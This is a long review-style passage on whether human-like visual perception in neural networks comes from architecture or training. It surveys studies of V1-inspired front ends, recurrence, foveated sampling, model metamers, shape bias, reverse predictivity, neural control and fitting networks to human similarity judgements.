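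The repeated measurements used different test images but only one trained network for each combination, so they can't show whether normalization would give the same modest gain after another training run. The claim that normalization made no difference without natural images is also doubtful. For the colourless images, the researchers describe the difference as not significant, but the published *p*-value is 0.000089, well below their own threshold of 0.001.

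Besides colour, the three collections (streets, reefs and pets) differ in the objects they contain and the categories the networks had to learn. Training on the same street scenes with altered colours would be a cleaner test. A network could also detect a colour change and still segment the scene correctly, so tolerating the change doesn't mean failing to detect it.

Even if the finding is right, it doesn't settle how much architecture matters in general. The study compared a drastic change to the training images, removing all their colour, with a small change to the architecture, adding a few normalization layers to a U-Net. Comparing a tiny change in lighting with a completely different architecture might have found that architecture had the larger effect. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues note that architecture strongly affects other aspects of colour vision in networks, including susceptibility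 to colour illusions.

The same experiment shows why robustness is a poor guide to alignment. When the researchers removed the colour from street scenes, the networks trained on colour scored 0.54 without normalization and 0.68 with it. When they restored the colour to the pet pictures, the networks trained without colour scored 0.72 without normalization and 0.66 with it. Normalization clearly improved robustness on the street scenes and reduced it on the pet pictures, although its effect on human-likeness was small or doubtful in both environments.

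### Building a better V1

Other researchers have replaced the first layers of a network with a model of V1. The best-known example is VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its front end is a fixed bank of filters that detect stripes and edges, with properties taken from measurements of monkey neurons. It also includes simple models of two types of V1 cell and adds noise resembling the variability of real neurons. The later layers learn to classify images in the usual way.

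VOneNets scored 18% higher than the same architectures without the front end on a benchmark that combined common image damage with adversarial attacks. Their resemblance to V1 is less informative because the designers built it in. A successor, EVNet, also models the retina and the relay between the eye and the cortex. It improved the match with V1 and raised shape bias, which bears more directly on human judgements than robustness does.

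In *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023), Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler examined four mechanisms one at a time. They modified the first block of a ResNet-50 and trained every version on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The first mechanism was centre-surround filters, which respond to the difference between a spot and its surroundings. The second was local filters, which can differ from one position to another, unlike those of a convolutional network. The third was tuned normalization, in which the strongest inhibition on each unit comes from a unit that detects a different feature at the same place. The fourth was cortical magnification, which enlarges the centre of the image relative to the edges.

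Each network's V1 score is the average of two measures. The first is how well a fitted linear map predicted the responses of monkey V1 neurons. The second is how closely 22 properties of the network's units, including preferred orientation and the size of the region to which a unit responds, matched those of real neurons.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Predicted responses | Matching properties | V1 score |
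|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 61.3% | 0.295 | 0.805 | 0.550 |
| With centre-surround filters | 61.0% | 0.304 | 0.786 | 0.545 |
| With local filters | 60.9% | 0.300 | 0.799 | 0.550 |
| With divisive normalization | 60.6% | 0.271 | 0.815 | 0.543 |
| With tuned normalization | 60.8% | 0.274 | 0.820 | 0.547 |
| With cortical magnification | 54.8% | 0.370 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
| With all except ordinary divisive normalization | 55.1% | 0.357 | 0.852 | 0.605 |

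Only cortical magnification raised the V1 score by itself. Both kinds of normalization made the properties of the units slightly more realistic but made their responses worse at predicting those of real neurons. Combining mechanisms produced the best score, which suggests that testing them individually can underestimate their value.

Adding a biological mechanism did not always have the effect its role in the brain would suggest. In the brain, centre-surround organisation helps explain how activity around a neuron's preferred region changes its response. But when Pogoncheff and colleagues added centre-surround filters, the network's match with V1 on this property fell from 0.820 to 0.773. They point out that an ordinary deep network can learn similar filters on its own.

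They also compared the effect of architecture with that of adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. Adversarial training alone raised the ordinary network's V1 score from 0.550 to 0.581. The four mechanisms alone raised it to 0.605, and both together raised it to 0.629. In this case architecture contributed more than adversarial training, and the combined gain was nearly the sum of the two separate gains.

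Raising the V1 score barely improved robustness. The ordinary network classified 27.8% of damaged pictures correctly. Tuned normalization raised this to 28.3%, and no other single mechanism improved it. The experiment is strong evidence that design can improve a model of V1, but it does not show whether design improves perceptual alignment, because the researchers did not compare the networks with human judgements.

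### Recurrence and feedback

Most networks in these studies process an image in one pass from the first layer to the last. A recurrent network has feedback between layers, so it can revise its response over several steps.

In 2018, Linsley, Serre and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two dots lay on the same winding curve among many others, a task that is easy for people. A network with a single recurrent layer matched or beat one-pass networks with far more weights. This suggests that recurrence makes some visual skills easier to learn, but it doesn't show that the network's judgements are human-like.

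Recurrent networks also compare well with people. Kietzmann and colleagues (2019) found that they were better than one-pass networks with a similar number of weights at reproducing how human brain activity changes shortly after an image appears. Spoerer and colleagues (2020) let recurrent networks run until they reached a set level of confidence, and found that the time a network needed for an image correlated with the time people took to categorise it. A one-pass network spends the same time on every image, so it can't show this pattern without some additional way of measuring difficulty. The correlation may arise partly because unclear images take longer for any system that gathers evidence over time.

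Recurrence seems to matter less when there are plenty of training images. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, the recurrent CORnet-S had an advantage only when training sets were small.

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the image encoder (convolutional or transformer) and the decoder (recurrent or transformer) while keeping the training data fixed. The decoder had more effect on how well the network's attention matched human behaviour, while the encoder had more effect on how well it matched brain data. Convolutional encoders did better than transformer encoders on both measures.

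These networks also included top-down signals, but the signals only roughly resemble feedback in the brain. They adjust the network's features during training and then stay fixed, whereas cortical feedback acts while a person is looking at something and can favour one location over the rest.

### Brain-like spatial layout

Neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex tend to respond to similar stimuli. V1 contains smooth maps of preferred orientation, and later areas contain patches that respond mainly to faces or places. A convolutional network has no such layout, because it applies the same filters everywhere.

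Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) built a topographic network by arranging the units of each layer on a sheet. Each unit had its own weights, and training penalised differences between the weights of neighbours. Orientation maps then formed in the first layer and category-selective areas in the last. The penalty encourages smooth maps, but the researchers did not specify which features the maps should represent.

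They also measured how well people recognise objects in different parts of the visual field. The topographic network matched the human pattern better than convolutional networks did. This is evidence of closer agreement with human behaviour, but the test favours the topographic network, because a convolutional network treats all positions nearly alike by design and so has little chance of reproducing differences between them. The result doesn't show that a topographic network would be better at judging distortions or the similarity of objects.

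Giving each position its own filters is probably not enough to make a network more like the brain. Pogoncheff and colleagues did this in one layer, without a penalty to keep neighbouring filters similar, and the V1 score stayed at 0.550.

### Foveated sampling

Human vision is sharpest in the fovea, the small central part of the retina, and becomes coarser towards the edges. Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026) estimate in *FOVI* that if every part of the visual field had as much space in V1 as the centre does, V1 would be 1.2 metres long, about 25 times its usual length. People can manage with a smaller V1 because they move their eyes to see different places in detail.

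FOVI brings the same arrangement to networks. At distance *r* from the centre of gaze, the density of samples along a line is proportional to

*M*(*r*) = 1 / (*r* + *a*)

A small *a* concentrates the samples in the centre, and a very large one spreads them almost evenly. With *a* = 0.5 and a visual field that extends 8 degrees from the centre, sampling is 17 times as dense at the centre as at the edge (8.5 / 0.5). The method then places the samples on a curved surface where they are evenly spaced, much as V1 does, so that a network can apply its filters there.

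For a fair comparison, Blauch and colleagues gave the control networks about the same number of samples. They adapted a small version of DINOv3 to each kind of input and measured its accuracy on ImageNet after a single look at each picture.

| Input | Samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Foveated (FOVI) | 3,976 | 70.0% |
| Almost uniform, same method | 4,032 | 69.3% |
| Uniform | 4,096 | 69.3% |
| Log-polar, an older foveated method | 4,096 | 64.3% |
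| Uniform, full resolution | 50,176 | 79.4% |

Foveation gained less than one percentage point over uniform sampling (73.5% against 72.6% with three looks at each picture). The log-polar method, which distorts the image, did poorly. This shows that the details of a biological mechanism can matter more than whether a network has it.

Blauch and colleagues also trained convolutional networks from scratch with different amounts of foveation. A moderate amount gave the best accuracy, apparently because photographers usually place the main object near the centre of an ImageNet picture. Cortical magnification reduced accuracy in Pogoncheff and colleagues' experiment, which fixed the gaze at the centre of every image. Averaging the network's outputs over five crops recovered most of the loss without changing the V1 score.

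As in the primate brain, FOVI's units respond to larger regions of the image farther from the centre of gaze. This similarity results from the spacing of the samples and disappears when the spacing is nearly uniform. The experiments measured accuracy and efficiency, not robustness to damage or agreement with human judgements. Blauch and colleagues suggest using FOVI to model crowding, which is people's difficulty recognising an object at the edge of their vision when other objects surround it. That would test whether a network with a human-like distribution of detail also makes human-like mistakes.

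## Tests designed to expose differences between networks and primates

Most scores for perceptual alignment are based on photographs on which people and any good network are likely to agree. Some researchers instead choose or create images to distinguish a network that works like human vision from one that only gives similar answers. Networks have failed many of these tests. Whether a failure is evidence against the idea that human-like perception emerges from training depends on its cause, which researchers can seldom identify from the test alone.

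### The argument over prediction

Bowers and colleagues base their scepticism about networks on a distinction between two kinds of experiment. In a prediction-based experiment, researchers use a large set of pictures that differ in many ways and compute a single score for how well a network predicts the responses of people or monkeys. In a controlled experiment, they change one property of the pictures and compare the effects. For example, they might replace photographs with line drawings of the same objects to test how much recognition depends on shape.

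A prediction score doesn't show which features produced it, because features occur together in natural images. Faces share colours and textures as well as a shape. If people recognised faces by shape and a network recognised them by texture, the two would still agree on most photographs. Bowers and colleagues borrow a comparison from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one even though the two work in entirely different ways.

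Wichmann and Geirhos discuss BagNet, a network that can use only small local features and so cannot represent an object's overall shape. Yet its errors and its sensitivity to different features were similar to those of standard networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-152, which suggests that those networks also rely largely on local features. Tests with pictures in which shape and texture conflict support this interpretation. Networks trained on ImageNet had a texture bias of between 57.1% and 82.8%, depending on the architecture.

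Brain-Score, the leading benchmark for comparing networks with brains, combines several sets of behavioural and neural data. Some come from controlled experiments, including one that compared photographs with line drawings. Bowers and colleagues object that Brain-Score averages over each experiment's conditions, which discards the information the experiments were designed to collect.

The criticism also applies to many experiments that compare trained networks differing in only one factor. Such an experiment can show that a new set of training images raised the score, but if the networks were tested on ordinary photographs, the experiment doesn't show which visual features the network now shares with people.

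*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with replies from other researchers, and the original team answered them in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues). Many of the replies they quote accept that current networks explain few psychological findings, but draw different conclusions. Wichmann and co-authors saw no evidence that new architectures, training images or methods could not overcome at least some of the failures. Spratling argued that a model of vision must at least be able to process images. Love and Mok accused Bowers's team of preferring toy models. Others proposed remedies, such as images closer to human experience, input from two eyes, or training for action as well as recognition.

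Bowers and colleagues say they do not want to abandon deep networks, and the first of the four approaches they recommend is to keep standard networks but change their architecture, training images and learning rules. However, they call the ability to identify photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry", because they think the purpose of a model is to explain. Their example is JIM, a model from 1992 that recognises only simple line drawings but accounts for people's sensitivity to how the parts of an object fit together.

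The critics are right about what prediction scores can establish. But their alternative, JIM, can't process photographs, so it has faced fewer tests than a network has. A network that can process any image is also useful to the critics, because researchers can test it in every controlled experiment that psychologists have devised.

If a network fails one of these tests and another with the same architecture passes after different training, the first network's training caused the failure. If the architecture can't perform the necessary computation with any weights, no training will help. Most failures are harder to interpret because nobody has yet found a network that passes. These failures are only weak evidence that training can't produce human-like perception, since networks with very different architectures have often learned from similar photographs with similar objectives.

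### Classic effects in trained and untrained networks

In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) looked for 13 well-known effects from psychology and neuroscience in networks that had not been trained to show them. They expressed each effect in terms of distances between images so they could test it in any layer.

In the Thatcher effect, for instance, turning the eyes and mouth of a photographed face upside down makes the face look grotesque, but people hardly notice the change when the whole picture is upside down. The distance between the normal and the altered face should therefore be greater when both are upright. The size of the effect is

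Thatcher index = (*d*upright − *d*inverted) / (*d*upright + *d*inverted)

If the distances are 6 and 4, the index is 0.2. The index is zero for a representation that copies the pixels, because turning both pictures upside down doesn't change the distance between them.

Jacob and colleagues tested VGG-16, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets, all trained on ImageNet labels, and an untrained VGG-16. They counted an effect as present if it appeared in the last layer.

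| Effect | What happens in people or primate neurons | Untrained network | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated sparseness | Neurons that are selective for shape are also selective for texture | Yes | All five |
| Relative size | Some neurons respond to the ratio of two parts' sizes | Yes | All five |
| Global advantage | A change in overall shape stands out more than a change in the small shapes that compose it | Yes | None |
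| Mirror confusion | *b* looks more like *d* than like *p* | No | All five |
| Scene incongruence | Objects are harder to recognise in the wrong setting | No | All five |
| Multiple objects | A neuron's response to several objects is the average of its responses to each | No | All five |
| Weber's law | The relative change in a line's length matters more than the absolute change | No | All five |
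| Thatcher effect | Altered features stand out only in an upright face | No | GoogLeNet only |
| 3D shape | A difference in 3D shape stands out more than the same difference in a flat pattern | No | None |
| Occlusion | Objects look much the same when one partly covers the other | No | None |
| Depth ordering | Swapping which object is in front makes little difference | No | None |
| Object parts | Objects divide at natural joints | No | None |
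| Surface invariance | Some neurons separate a pattern from the curve of the surface it is on | No | None |

The trained VGG-16 shows six of the 13 effects, so the claim that networks account for "almost no" psychological findings looks too strong. But some of the six are properties of neurons, and "yes" means only that the effect goes in the right direction. For example, relative size had a far smaller effect in the network than in monkey IT, while the wrong setting lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 27 percentage points, about twice the drop in people.

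The Thatcher effect gives the clearest evidence about training. Jacob and colleagues compared three networks with similar architectures. The untrained network did not show the effect, and the one trained on objects showed it only in some intermediate layers. In the one trained to recognise faces, the effect grew from layer to layer and remained strong at the end. Training can therefore determine whether an architecture passes this test. The face-trained network probably showed the effect because its training faces, like most faces people see, were upright.

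Global advantage, by contrast, was present in the untrained network, and training on ImageNet reversed it, so that changes in the small shapes mattered more than changes in the overall shape. Jacob and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's fine distinctions are the cause, and they suggest training the same architecture on very distinct classes. The eight-class networks of Mehta and Bonner would suit such a test well.

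The untrained network's successes call for some caution. It also seemed to average its responses to several objects perfectly, but only because any two pictures produced almost the same activity in the layer tested (a correlation of 0.98). Jacob and colleagues rightly count this as a failure. The global advantage index is a ratio of distances, so it too can be high in a network that barely distinguishes the pictures.

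The last five effects in the table were absent from every network. Either architecture or training could explain this, because all five trained networks process images in one pass and learned from the same labels. Labelling photographs requires little knowledge of which objects are behind others. Some evidence suggests that training matters for 3D shape, because a network trained on several views of each scene matched people on a different test. The evidence is less clear for occlusion, where training on labels brought VGG-16 closer to the human pattern but did not fully reproduce it.

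### Images that a network can't tell apart

Jacob and colleagues could test only effects that psychologists already knew about. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a method that can reveal differences nobody has thought of. Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart. For instance, two mixtures of different wavelengths of light can look the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces practically the same activity in some layer of a network.

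Such images exist because a network discards information. A unit that adds up the brightness of two pixels, for example, responds with 8 to both (3, 5) and (8, 0), so any layer that receives only this sum cannot distinguish the two pairs. Some of this loss is useful, because a network has to ignore many differences between pictures to recognise a cat in any position and any light. If it ignores the same differences as people do, its metamers of a cat picture should still look like cats to people.

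To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded the activity *A* that a photograph produced in a chosen layer. They then gave the network an image of random noise, which produced different activity *A*′, and calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the mismatch

‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖

The researchers made many small adjustments to all the pixels of an image to bring the network activity it produced closer to that produced by a photograph. In training, by contrast, the pictures stay fixed and the weights change. They kept the resulting image only if its activity matched the photograph's far better than chance and the network put both images in the same category. In a one-pass network, matching one layer guarantees a match in all later layers, because those layers receive no other input.

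People then saw the metamers and chose among 16 categories, so guesses would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from the first layers were easy to recognise, but recognition fell with depth and was close to chance for the last layers. Many of these images looked like noise, although the network classified them as reliably as the original photographs. The first five networks tested included those then ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well networks predict neural activity.

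Feather and colleagues tried several changes to the networks.

| Change | Kind of change | Effect on how well people recognised the metamers |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger image collections | Training | Still near chance in the last layers |
| Self-supervised learning | Training | Some gains in middle layers, near chance at the end |
| Pictures with altered textures | Training | None |
| Adversarial training | Training | Clear improvement |
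| Random changes to pixels during training | Training | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
| Smoothing before each reduction in resolution | Architecture | Clear improvement |
| A front end modelled on V1 | Architecture | Much less recognisable than with smoothing |

The smoothing corrects a fault called aliasing. When a network shrinks a feature map by keeping, for example, every second position, fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, as when a striped shirt shimmers on television. Blurring the map slightly beforehand prevents this. Smoothing made AlexNet about as resistant to adversarial attacks as the V1 front end did, but people recognised the smoothed network's metamers much more easily. Resistance to attacks therefore doesn't show whether a network ignores the same things as people. How well a network predicted V1, V2, V4 or IT also had no significant relation to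 how recognisable its metamers were.

The test doesn't depend on what human metamers look like, so it would still work if human vision had equally strange metamers, as it might if anyone could search for them in the same way. If a network discarded only information that people also discard when they recognise objects, people would recognise all its metamers. A more reasonable criticism is that the method searches for strange images that no one will ever meet, since a network could fail this test and still agree with people on every natural photograph.

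Both architecture and training affect the outcome, but neither has closed the gap. Other networks also failed to recognise most of the late-layer metamers, and those they did recognise tended to be the ones that people recognised. Much of what each network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. A feature that all networks lack would not produce this pattern. Training seems to let a network ignore many things that never affect its answers during training, and which ones it ignores varies between networks. Adversarial training reduces what a network can ignore by including altered pictures that would otherwise cause errors, and smoothing does so by limiting what the network can compute.

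### Recognition from overall shape

Texture bias doesn't explain the metamers, since training on pictures with altered textures made no difference to them. It may still explain why networks do badly when they have only an object's outline. Biyu He's group at New York University tested this on a large scale in an *iScience* study whose first author was Mugihiko Kato. According to the Swiss newspaper report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026), the group altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks that varied in design and type of training.

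Some pictures were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable contour. A third type filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal details but not its large outline. The networks were consistently worse than people at recognising objects from silhouettes alone, and none reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions.

This looks like evidence for an architectural limit because so many designs share the weakness. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the paper treats the gap as structural rather than as a problem of data or scale. But according to Voss, the paper's leading hypothesis is that networks learn from their training data to use texture first, because texture and label go together so reliably in large collections of photographs. The proposed remedies include new architectures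 and new training images, with no estimate of how much either would help.

Testing two hundred designs doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because the networks varied in architecture but learned mainly from photographs. People also see shadows, road signs, cartoons and distant figures against the sky, and children learn the names of animals from simple drawings. Training a network on silhouettes wouldn't settle the question, because passing the test would then show only that the network had learned it. A better experiment changes the training in a way unrelated to silhouettes. The developmental diet, which imitates an infant's poor vision, did this and raised shape bias in both convolutional networks and transformers.

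Differences between networks also suggest that the weakness is not fixed. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 networks on pairs of pictures that arrange the same local textures differently to depict different objects. A network has to recognise both objects, which it can't do from local texture alone. Scores varied widely. The best networks included DINOv2, which learned without labels, and SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP, which learned from captions.

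All three are transformers, so their architecture may have helped. The high-scoring networks relied on exchanging information between distant parts of the picture, and they failed when the researchers restricted how far it could travel. But other transformers can also exchange information this way, so this ability is probably not enough without training that makes it useful.

The size of the human advantage depends on the task. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, researchers covered the outlines of objects with textures from other objects and removed shading and other cues to depth. Five leading networks classified the pictures by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. People were right in 87% of trials when asked for the shape and 56% when asked for the texture, but an ordinary classifier can't be told which to report. The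 researchers reply that this can't explain the gap, because the networks would have scored only 61% even if either answer had counted as correct. That is a fair reply about accuracy, but it doesn't show how much people would have relied on shape without instructions.

Other experiments have tried to train a missing ability directly, with mixed success. One such ability is contour integration, the grouping of separate, aligned edges into one continuous line, as when people see the outline of an animal through grass. Doshi (2025) found that standard convolutional networks trained to recognize objects lack this ability but can acquire it through further training. So the architecture can support contour integration, but training on ordinary object labels doesn't teach it.

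The relations between an object's parts are a harder case. Bowers and colleagues cite work by Malhotra and co-authors in which networks failed to represent objects by their parts and relations even after explicit training. This is much stronger evidence for an architectural limit than a failure by off-the-shelf networks, because the experimenters had tried to teach the networks the ability, but it applies only to the architectures and training methods they used. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the designers of AlexNet, also thinks that people divide scenes into wholes and parts, and has proposed new kinds of network to represent this hierarchy.

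### An illusion that depends on what came before

All the tests above use single images, but human perception also depends on what a person has just seen. After someone watches steady motion in one direction, a stationary object can appear shifted the opposite way. Elizaveta Yakubovskaya, Kohitij Kar and colleagues at York University looked for this illusion in people, macaques and artificial networks, and published their study in *Current Biology* in autumn 2026 (Neuroscience News, *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision*, 2026).

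People reported seeing the object's position shift. In the macaques, the researchers recorded neurons in IT and estimated the object's position from their activity. The estimated position moved in the same direction as in the human illusion, although the picture of the object had not changed. In standard artificial networks, the represented position still matched the object's actual position in the image.

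For a network that processes each image separately, this result follows from the design. Its response to the image at time *t* is

*r*<sub>*t*</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

so the same image always produces the same response, whatever came before. An aftereffect requires some trace *s* of earlier activity:

*r*<sub>*t*</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

No set of training images can supply the trace if the architecture cannot store it. The illusion is therefore the clearest example here of a failure that points to architecture.

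Designers could test whether the aftereffect emerges without being built in by giving a network a general ability to carry information from one moment to the next and training it on video. If the aftereffect emerged, the architecture would have made it possible and training would have produced it. If it didn't, designers might next make units respond less after long activity, as many neurons do. Neuroscience News reports that neuroscientists increasingly regard such illusions as signs of efficient computation, which gives some reason to expect them in a network trained to use its resources well.

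Because monkeys' IT neurons follow the human illusion, it probably arises from visual processing that people share with other primates and that doesn't require language. Other differences between people and networks may have a different origin. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, discusses experiments in which monkeys learned rules for sorting pictures and applied them to new ones. They learned many rules, such as animate versus inanimate, but failed when human culture defined the categories. In this respect they were closer to networks trained only on images than to people. A more brain-like visual architecture would not close that gap, since monkeys have a primate visual system and still fail. Human labels or captions are a more promising source of such categories.

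### Predicting in both directions

Kar has also questioned the usual comparison between networks and neurons. Researchers call a network brain-like when its activity predicts the activity of neurons in areas such as IT. Kar points out in the Ukrainian report *Штучний інтелект, можливо, працює не так, як людський мозок* (Футуро) that scientists have mostly tested this in one direction. His alternative, called reverse predictivity, tests how well the neurons predict the network.

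If *X* is the network's activity and *Y* the neurons' responses, as in an encoding model, the two directions are:

forward: *Y* ≈ *XW*

reverse: *X* ≈ *YV*

A forward map can give zero weight to any unit that doesn't help, so useless units barely affect the forward score. The reverse map has to predict every unit. Suppose a network has three units, two of which behave exactly like two recorded neurons while the third responds to watermarks. The forward map ignores the third unit and predicts both neurons perfectly. In the reverse direction, the neurons predict two units perfectly and the third not at all. A high forward score shows that the network contains what the neurons represent, but only the reverse score shows how much else it contains.

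The study found that even networks that predict brain activity very accurately can rely on internal processes that the brain doesn't use. The metamer results also revealed sensitivities and blind spots peculiar to each network. Similarly, Mahner and colleagues found that networks mix widely shared dimensions with idiosyncratic ones, and that the shared ones match people better.

A low reverse score is harder to interpret than a high forward one because electrodes record from only a tiny fraction of the neurons in IT. A network unit may be unpredictable only because the sample didn't include its counterpart in the brain. One control is to predict one monkey's neurons from an equally small sample of another's. If that works well and predicting the network's units doesn't, the small sample doesn't explain the low score.

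Reverse predictivity alone doesn't separate the effects of architecture from those of training, but researchers could apply it to networks that differ in only one of the two. The very wide untrained networks of Kazemian and colleagues would be an interesting case, because a reverse score would show how many of the networks' random features have any counterpart in the brain.

### Using networks to control neurons

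*Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, tests networks' neural predictions with the kind of controlled experiment critics have demanded. The researchers note that hundreds of networks predict the responses of visual neurons equally well. To tell the networks apart, they used each one to design new images, then showed those images to monkeys while recording from the neurons.

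Researchers first fit an encoding model to each neuron, then change an ordinary picture in ways the model predicts will raise or lower the neuron's firing. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, calls this technique feature accentuation because it strengthens the features the model uses. For each neuron, the researchers make a series of images meant to produce 11 different firing rates, some within the neuron's normal range and others far beyond it. If the model has identified the features that drive the neuron, the measured rates should follow the intended ones.

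Networks that had seemed equally good at prediction differed in how well they controlled the neurons. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, say that success at control varies dramatically and that strong prediction does not ensure it.

A hypothetical neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its firing rate equals the curvature of an object's outline, and that objects in natural photographs are always as furry as they are curved. A model that predicts the firing rate from curvature and one that predicts it from fur will both be perfectly accurate on those photographs. But suppose researchers use each model to alter a picture in which curvature and fur are both 4, aiming to raise the firing rate from 4 to 10. With the first model, they increase the curvature to 10, and the neuron fires at 10. With the second, they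 add fur without changing the outline, so the neuron still fires at 4.

More photographs would not have revealed the difference, because the two features always occur together in them. This is the argument of Bowers and colleagues applied to a single neuron. Neural data can also support a controlled test, which suggests that their objection is to how researchers have used such data. In their response, they mention a similar warning from Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who reported that RSA scores fell greatly when researchers manipulated images to test a theory.

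Images designed to drive a neuron beyond its normal range are very unusual, so a model could fail on them and still be accurate for everything an animal normally sees. Failures within the normal range are therefore stronger evidence against the model, though even those don't show whether its architecture or its training caused them.

The result does weaken one argument against the importance of architecture, which is that different designs predict brain responses about equally well after enough training. If networks with equal prediction scores can differ greatly in how well they control neurons, then architecture, training objectives and image collections may all make differences that the scores don't capture. A plateau in prediction is therefore no longer good evidence that any of these factors has stopped mattering.

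## Training networks on human judgements

Researchers can also keep a network's architecture and original training and add human judgements as further supervision. They can freeze the network and adjust only how much each of its features counts towards similarity. If the network then matches people on new images, the original training had already produced the right features, but in the wrong proportions. Researchers can instead retrain the whole network, but it may then learn new features from the judgements. A match would therefore show that the architecture can support human-like judgements, but not that ordinary training leads to them.

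### Calibrating a perceptual distance

The network distances that ranked distortions roughly as people do give every filter equal weight. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which each filter has its own weight, so that the squared difference at each position becomes

‖*w*<sub>*l*</sub> ⊙ (*ŷ*<sub>*l*</sub>(*h*, *w*) − *ŷ*<sub>0,*l*</sub>(*h*, *w*))‖²

The list *w*<sub>*l*</sub> holds one weight for each filter in layer *l*, and ⊙ multiplies each filter's difference by its weight. No weight may be negative, because a larger difference shouldn't make two pictures count as more alike. AlexNet has only 1,152 of these weights, and Zhang and colleagues set them using about 300,000 judgements of artificial distortions. For comparison, they retrained all of AlexNet on the same judgements, and trained another AlexNet from random weights on the judgements alone.

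| Version of AlexNet | Artificial distortions | Output of real programs |
|---|---|---|
| Object labels only | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| Object labels, then calibrated filter weights | 78.7 | 65.3 |
| Object labels, then all weights retrained | 80.6 | 64.3 |
| Human judgements only | 80.2 | 65.2 |
| Typical person | 82.6 | 69.5 |

The right-hand column is the fairer test, because none of the networks was trained on judgements of real programs' output. Calibration raised those scores only slightly, by 0.3 points for AlexNet, 1.1 for SqueezeNet and 1.5 for VGG. Retraining the whole network gave the best scores on the kinds of distortion used in training, but on real programs' output it did worse than calibration for all three networks, and AlexNet fell below its original score.

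The network trained only on human judgements scored about the same on real programs as the one trained only on object labels. AlexNet therefore learned about as much of what matters for this task from object labels as it could from 300,000 human judgements. This supports the view that human-like perception emerges from training, although both versions still score more than four points below a typical person.

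### A linear map learned from odd-one-out choices

For similarity between objects, a network's original weighting of its features is much further from the human one. To correct this, Joshua Peterson, Joshua Abbott and Thomas Griffiths kept a network's features fixed and learned only how much each should count in predicting people's similarity ratings. They described the method in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017).

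Muttenthaler and colleagues used a more flexible version, in which a square table of weights *W* can mix features as well as rescale them. The similarity of images *i* and *j* becomes *S*<sub>*ij*</sub> = (*Wx*<sub>*i*</sub>) · (*Wx*<sub>*j*</sub>), and the probability that *a* and *b* are the most similar pair in a triplet is

*p*(*a*, *b*) = exp *S*<sub>*ab*</sub> / (exp *S*<sub>*ij*</sub> + exp *S*<sub>*ik*</sub> + exp *S*<sub>*jk*</sub>)

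If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, for instance, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The fitting procedure looks for the *W* that minimises

−(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*s*</sub> log *p*(*a*<sub>*s*</sub>, *b*<sub>*s*</sub>) + λ‖*W*‖²

where *a*<sub>*s*</sub> and *b*<sub>*s*</sub> are the two images that the person left together in triplet *s*. The first term is 0.41 for a triplet if the person's pair had probability 0.67, and 1.41 if it had 0.24. The second term discourages large weights.

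To check that *W* had not just memorised the objects, the researchers fitted it on two thirds of the THINGS objects and tested it on triplets drawn only from the remaining third. The table shows odd-one-out accuracy, which has a noise ceiling of about 67%.

| Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, three billion labelled images | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| CLIP, large transformer | 46.7% | 60.6% |
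| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50, jigsaw puzzles | 39.6% | 50.1% |

The jigsaw network's result is evidence that even a fit this flexible cannot produce agreement from just any features. Its representation is longer than CLIP's, so *W* had more weights to adjust, yet it scored ten points lower. CLIP must have contained information about objects that the jigsaw network lacked. Fitting the same map to an untrained network would be a stricter control.

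The map also generalised to the two datasets in which people arranged pictures on a screen, although it had not been fitted to either. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reports that the correlation between CLIP's similarities and people's rose from 0.36 to 0.73 on one dataset and from 0.36 to 0.64 on the other.

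The fitted networks still lack some of what people use in their judgements. After fitting, the networks trained on captions or on three billion labelled images all scored between 60% and 61.5%, although the largest collection had over ten times as many images as the smallest. A statistical model fitted directly to the human choices reaches 64%, though it works only for the objects it was fitted to. The features that matter most to people were easy to recover from most networks, while minor ones, such as whether an object has to do with sport or royalty, were harder. Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more images would close the gap. They tested only linear maps, so a more complicated map might recover more.

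### The danger of fitting one kind of judgement

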